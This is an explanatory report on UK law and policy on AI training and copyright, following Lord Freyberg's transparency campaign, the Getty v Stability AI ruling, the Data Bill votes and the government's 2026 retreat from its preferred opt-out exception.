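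The High Court considered part of the problem in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty accused Stability of scraping millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. But Getty later accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned that claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or dealing in infringing copies, which stops a trader from selling pirated goods made abroad by others. An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy, because training it in Britain would have involved copying Getty's pictures without permission.

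Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that a model could be an "article", but held that an infringing copy must contain the copyright work (Fairhurst, 2026, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*). She found that Stable Diffusion did not contain Getty's pictures. Training adjusts the numbers that control what a model produces, and according to the judgment, published by The National Archives, the model does not store the training data. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over older versions of the model that had reproduced its watermark.

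The court did not decide whether training a model on copyright works without permission infringes UK copyright. The judge stated expressly in a later order that she had not ruled on the abandoned claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Her judgment therefore neither confirmed nor contradicted Freyberg's view of copying in Britain.

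The Getty case exposed a gap in Freyberg's plan. Getty could see its own watermark in Stable Diffusion's pictures and could afford to sue, but it had no claim over the training without evidence that the copying had happened in the UK. A list of copied works would have solved that problem only if it also showed that the copying took place in the UK. Amendment 204 was meant to close this gap. By 2 June 2025 Freyberg was recommending an amendment that he said "demands transparency alone".

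The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, on the ground that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy". Fairhurst thinks the appeal may be less straightforward, because the judgment also relied on complex findings of fact and on concessions by Getty. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, companies could be barred from selling or distributing models in the UK that they trained abroad without the permission UK law would have required. That would achieve much of what Amendment 204 set out to do. But other issues will stay open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates, including the abandoned claim about training. If Getty loses, an artist who learns which company copied her work abroad could still have no copyright claim in Britain over the training.

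## Did Freyberg's position match the "Make It Fair" campaign, and what became of the proposal?

Freyberg had much the same aims as "Make It Fair", the creative industries' public campaign against the proposal, and they shared allies. But he does not name the campaign in his main speeches on the Data Bill, and he had begun objecting three months before it started.

The campaign began on 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation. *Make It Fair* (2025), a release from CEPIC, a picture agencies' trade body, reports that national and regional daily newspapers all carried the same cover, which warned that the government wanted to let big technology platforms use British creative work "without our permission or payment". The same day, 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios in a parallel protest launched by Newton-Rex.

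Pan Macmillan's *The ‘Make it Fair’ campaign* names the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of rights holders and trade bodies, as the organiser. CEPIC's *AI And Copyright Consultation*, issued when the consultation opened, lists DACS as a member of the coalition, alongside the Financial Times, Getty Images and the record industry's BPI. The British Copyright Council said it backed the campaign as a coalition member, and DACS probably did the same. It is unclear whether DACS did anything more under the campaign's name.

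The newspapers' cover did not mention that owners would be able to opt out, whereas Freyberg had spent most of his January speech on the opt-out. A survey cited in the News Media Association's *Make It Fair* found that 69% of Britons supported the aim of stopping changes that would let AI firms use creative works without permission or payment. That aim does not mention an opt-out either, so people who supported it might still have accepted an exception with a good one. The association, which represents newspapers, also says that 11.2 million people saw the campaign on its first day and that more than a third of them responded, for example by contacting their MP or posting on social media. That would be nearly four million people, which is hard to believe.

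### Where did Freyberg and the campaign differ?

Freyberg and the coalition barely differed on the main points. The coalition rejected the new exception and said developers should have to ask permission. Like Freyberg, it insisted that the law was already clear. In its statement, reproduced in ACID's *Creative Rights in AI Coalition*, it said the only uncertainty was who had already used British work without paying. This argument has the same weakness as Freyberg's, because it does not address copying done abroad.

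The coalition also wanted transparency without any weakening of copyright in return, as Freyberg had requested from the minister in January. Freyberg and the coalition both expected disclosure to lead to licensing, and both supported Kidron's amendments. The News Media Association had publicised those amendments eleven weeks before the campaign, in a release that named Freyberg, Lord Clement-Jones and Labour's Lord Stevenson as signatories. AOP's *Government Must Act Against Copyright Theft By AI Firms* (2024) reprints the release, in which the novelist Kate Mosse said that an opt-out would not work because authors did not have the time. Freyberg made the same argument about artists.

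Freyberg and the campaign differed in whose income they had in mind. A newspaper group or record company controls a large catalogue and employs lawyers, so it can negotiate with an AI company directly. Freyberg spoke mainly for freelance painters, illustrators and photographers, who can't. Their interests only partly overlap with the publishers'. If an AI company pays for a newspaper's archive, a freelance photographer whose pictures are in it may get nothing, depending on her contract. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the UK Government that few licensing deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small. A licensing market could therefore satisfy much of the coalition while leaving the artists Freyberg spoke for little better off, which is why he emphasised collecting societies so strongly.

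In October 2025 four visual artists' organisations (DACS, the Association of Photographers, the Association of Illustrators and PICSEL) issued a joint statement seeking payment for past training, according to The Art Newspaper (2025). Isabelle Doran, chief executive of the Association of Photographers, said that 58% of photographers in its survey had been affected by generative AI. Payment for past training would partly address Freyberg's complaint about models already trained.

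### How did the Data Bill pass without a disclosure duty?

Kidron led the opposition in Parliament. Peers first voted her clauses into the Data Bill in January 2025, against the government's wishes (Complete Music Update, *UK government is “giving away the property rights” of creators, warn Lords*, 2025). After MPs removed them, peers backed a series of narrower amendments on transparency, but the Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected each one.

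| Lords vote, 2025 | For | Against | What the Commons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 | Removed the clauses in committee |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | Rejected the amendment on 14 May |
| 19 May | 287 | 118 | Rejected the amendment on 22 May |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | Rejected the amendment on 3 June |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 | Rejected the amendment on 10 June and offered a compromise |

Ministers argued mainly that this was the wrong bill and the wrong time for copyright protections. When Freyberg asked in March whether the Bill could include them, Baroness Jones replied that it would be premature to legislate before the government had studied the consultation responses. In the Commons on 22 May, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the Bill's purpose was to make better use of data, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*. He also told MPs that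 the argument was "not a competition about who loves the sector most".

The Lords could embarrass the government with these votes, but most peers were unwilling to defeat a bill the elected House wanted. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Berkeley told peers on 4 June that Kidron had made clear this was her "last stand" and that nobody was trying to defeat the Bill. A week later he moved the amendment on public disclosure that Freyberg supported, then withdrew it, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill passes as Lords concede*. The Bill became law on 19 June.

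The compromise is in sections 135 and 136 of the Act. Section 135 required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment of each of the four options in the consultation. Section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, covering transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement. Both were due within nine months, by 18 March 2026. Neither section required AI companies to disclose anything or the government to change the law.

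Freyberg and Kidron did not get what they had asked for. But ministers now had a deadline for setting out the evidence behind their own proposal, and there turned out to be little of it.

### Were ministers listening mainly to technology companies?

Freyberg thought his position matched the "Make It Fair" campaign's. According to Parallel Parliament, he said in the final Lords debate on the Bill that governments had built AI policy around "those with the deepest vested interests", meaning AI companies. He had spent part of the spring trying to find out whom the government had met.

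On 3 March 2025, Lord Freyberg asked how many meetings ministers and officials had held on AI and copyright since July 2024, and with which side. Lord Vallance replied with a table of estimates for officials in the technology and culture departments. As reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Freyberg*, the table has separate columns for meetings with the creative industries, with AI companies, and with both. It shows only two numbers each for July, August and September, and it is unclear which column is blank.

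In the five months with complete figures, October to February, officials held 41 meetings with the creative industries alone, 34 with AI companies alone and 17 with both. The blanks in the summer probably mean that there were no joint meetings. If so, the eight-month totals are 52 for the creative industries and 39 for AI companies. AI companies had more meetings, by 45 to 41, only if officials held no separate meetings with the creative industries all summer.

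These figures don't support Freyberg's charge, and the timing of the meetings counts against it. In October and November, just before the government published its proposal, officials held 20 meetings with only the creative industries and nine with only AI companies. AI companies had more of these meetings only between December and February, by 25 to 21, and the consultation was open for most of that period.

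Still, the number of meetings is weak evidence of influence. The creative industries have dozens of trade bodies that might each want a meeting, and one conversation with the head of a large AI company could matter more than ten of those. The estimate also left out ministers' meetings, which the government publishes separately. Vallance added that the government does not routinely publish minutes of officials' meetings, so Freyberg could not check what anyone had asked for or been promised.

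Freyberg asked a narrower question on 11 March, about meetings with the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister. The culture department said it had held none on AI and copyright. Vallance said his own department regularly met a range of organisations on the subject, including the institute, but he did not give the number, dates or outcomes of the meetings, all of which Freyberg had requested. The two answers suggest that the departments were hearing from different people, but do not show whether the institute changed the policy.

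In February Freyberg had also asked what the culture department was doing to support the arts in its discussions with the technology department. Baroness Twycross answered that the two departments worked closely together and that ministers would not make a decision until they had a practical plan that met all their objectives.

### How did the government come to drop its preferred option?

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the opt-out. UK Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (2025) records the interim report that Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, made in December 2025. The figures published with it covered only people who had used the online form. Of these, 88% wanted compulsory licensing, 7% wanted no change, 3% chose the government's preferred option and 0.5% chose a broad exception without an opt-out. When the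 government recounted in March 2026 to include preferences sent by email, support for no change rose to 10%.

The respondents chose to take part, most came from the creative industries, and many copied or adapted template answers circulated by campaigners. The figures show how united and well organised the creative industries were, but not what share of the country, or even of artists, wanted compulsory licensing.

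Freyberg's position also fitted the government's options badly, because his plan, existing law plus transparency, falls somewhere between no change and compulsory licensing. Many people who chose compulsory licensing wanted much the same. According to the UK Government, they often supported current copyright law, and the stronger measures they wanted were mostly about enforcement. The gap between the 88% and the 7% therefore exaggerates the disagreement among opponents of the exception.

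The proposal also had little support among AI companies and researchers, some of whom complained that an exception with an opt-out would still be stricter than the rules in other countries and so would not make Britain competitive. According to Pinsent Masons, Kendall told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the proposal was "not a terribly popular preferred option".

On 6 March the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had heard from Selhi and Newton-Rex, published its report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*. Twelve days later Kendall announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option". In her statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026), she said the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out, and she cited the Lords committee in support of taking more time.

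Opposition was only part of the explanation. In the report it published that day, the government admitted that it had limited and uncertain evidence about how copyright affected AI development in the UK. It was unsure whether reform would attract significant investment and expected most training to happen in the countries with the most permissive rules. This badly weakened its best argument from 2024, that a looser rule would bring training to Britain. If the companies stayed in the United States anyway, British artists would have given up part of their copyright for little benefit.

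The government's new position was milder than Freyberg's claim that there was "no objective case" for the exception. The government thought the case was unproven, and it promised to gather more evidence and consider other approaches. It did not rule out a future exception, with or without an opt-out.

The government also put off the decision Freyberg most wanted. Kendall promised a review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data, and a working group on whether the government should help independent creators license their work. The government would also consult on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness, and set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. It agreed that transparency could help rights holders assert their rights, but it did not propose a legal duty, and it decided not to intervene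 in the licensing market for now.

### What did Freyberg ask in his last weeks in the Lords?

Freyberg submitted written questions before and after the announcement. Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces them with the replies, all from Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister.

Lloyd answered four of Freyberg's questions on 17 March, the day before the report came out. He had asked whether the government would require developers to keep and disclose records of the copyright works they used, and whether it was considering this separately from any exception. He also asked about a possible exemption for "commercial research, science and research", which raised the concern behind his Amendment 60 more directly. The other questions covered economic impact and other countries' approaches. Lloyd mostly told him to wait for the report, which was reasonable given the timing, but she did not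 rule out a research exemption.

Lord Freyberg received answers to six more questions on 28 April, the day before he lost his seat. Three of the questions were about transparency. He asked whether copyright law could work for AI training without mandatory disclosure, and whether ministers would introduce a disclosure duty independent of any exception, by what procedure and when. He also asked about a duty on developers of generative AI systems "available in the UK". That wording would cover models trained abroad, a problem he had mostly left to others since 2024.

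Lloyd gave much the same reply to all three, saying that transparency could help rights holders and that the government would work with industry and experts on best practice. She did not say whether the law could be enforced without a duty to disclose, and she gave no timetable for one. Best practice is much weaker than what Freyberg had asked for, because a company can ignore it.

He also asked how very small creative businesses could protect their rights, and suggested low-cost dispute resolution, collective enforcement or action by a regulator. This was probably the most useful of his late questions, because a disclosure list helps an artist only if she can afford to act on it. Lloyd said the government would look at enforcement and consider how any proposals would affect individuals and micro-businesses, but she did not commit to any of his three suggestions.

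Freyberg's legal point was weaker. He asked whether an impact assessment that chose no preferred option met the government's obligations under section 135. Lloyd replied that the section required an assessment of each of the four options, and that the government had published it. She was right, since the requirement did not oblige ministers to choose. Freyberg also asked what further evidence they would collect and when they would legislate. Lloyd said they would address the gaps and would not reform the law until they were confident that the changes would meet their objectives.

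### What has happened since?

The government replied to the Lords committee in May 2026, after Freyberg had left. Its fullest public statement on disclosure since then came on 27 August, in response to a petition. Edward Phelan, who started the petition, wanted the law to require AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, which entitled it to a government response.

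In that response, published with Phelan in *Protect creators' rights*, the government said its review would consider proposals such as a statutory duty. It was also asking what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. This is slightly more encouraging for Freyberg's side than the April answers, which mentioned only best practice. But the government did not promise to legislate, and said any requirement would have to be workable and proportionate.

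The government had reorganised its departments, and by autumn it was no longer obvious which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask. She said many people in the creative industries had been relieved in March, but the government had yet to explain what regulatory action it would take.

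Her letter also shows that the promised work was moving slowly. The consultation on digital replicas was due in the summer, and she was still asking when it would start. She also asked whether the labelling taskforce would produce its interim report in the autumn as planned, when the review of creators' control and transparency would appear, and what the government was doing to support collective licensing for smaller creators. She requested answers by 30 October, but no published reply had been found by early December 2026.
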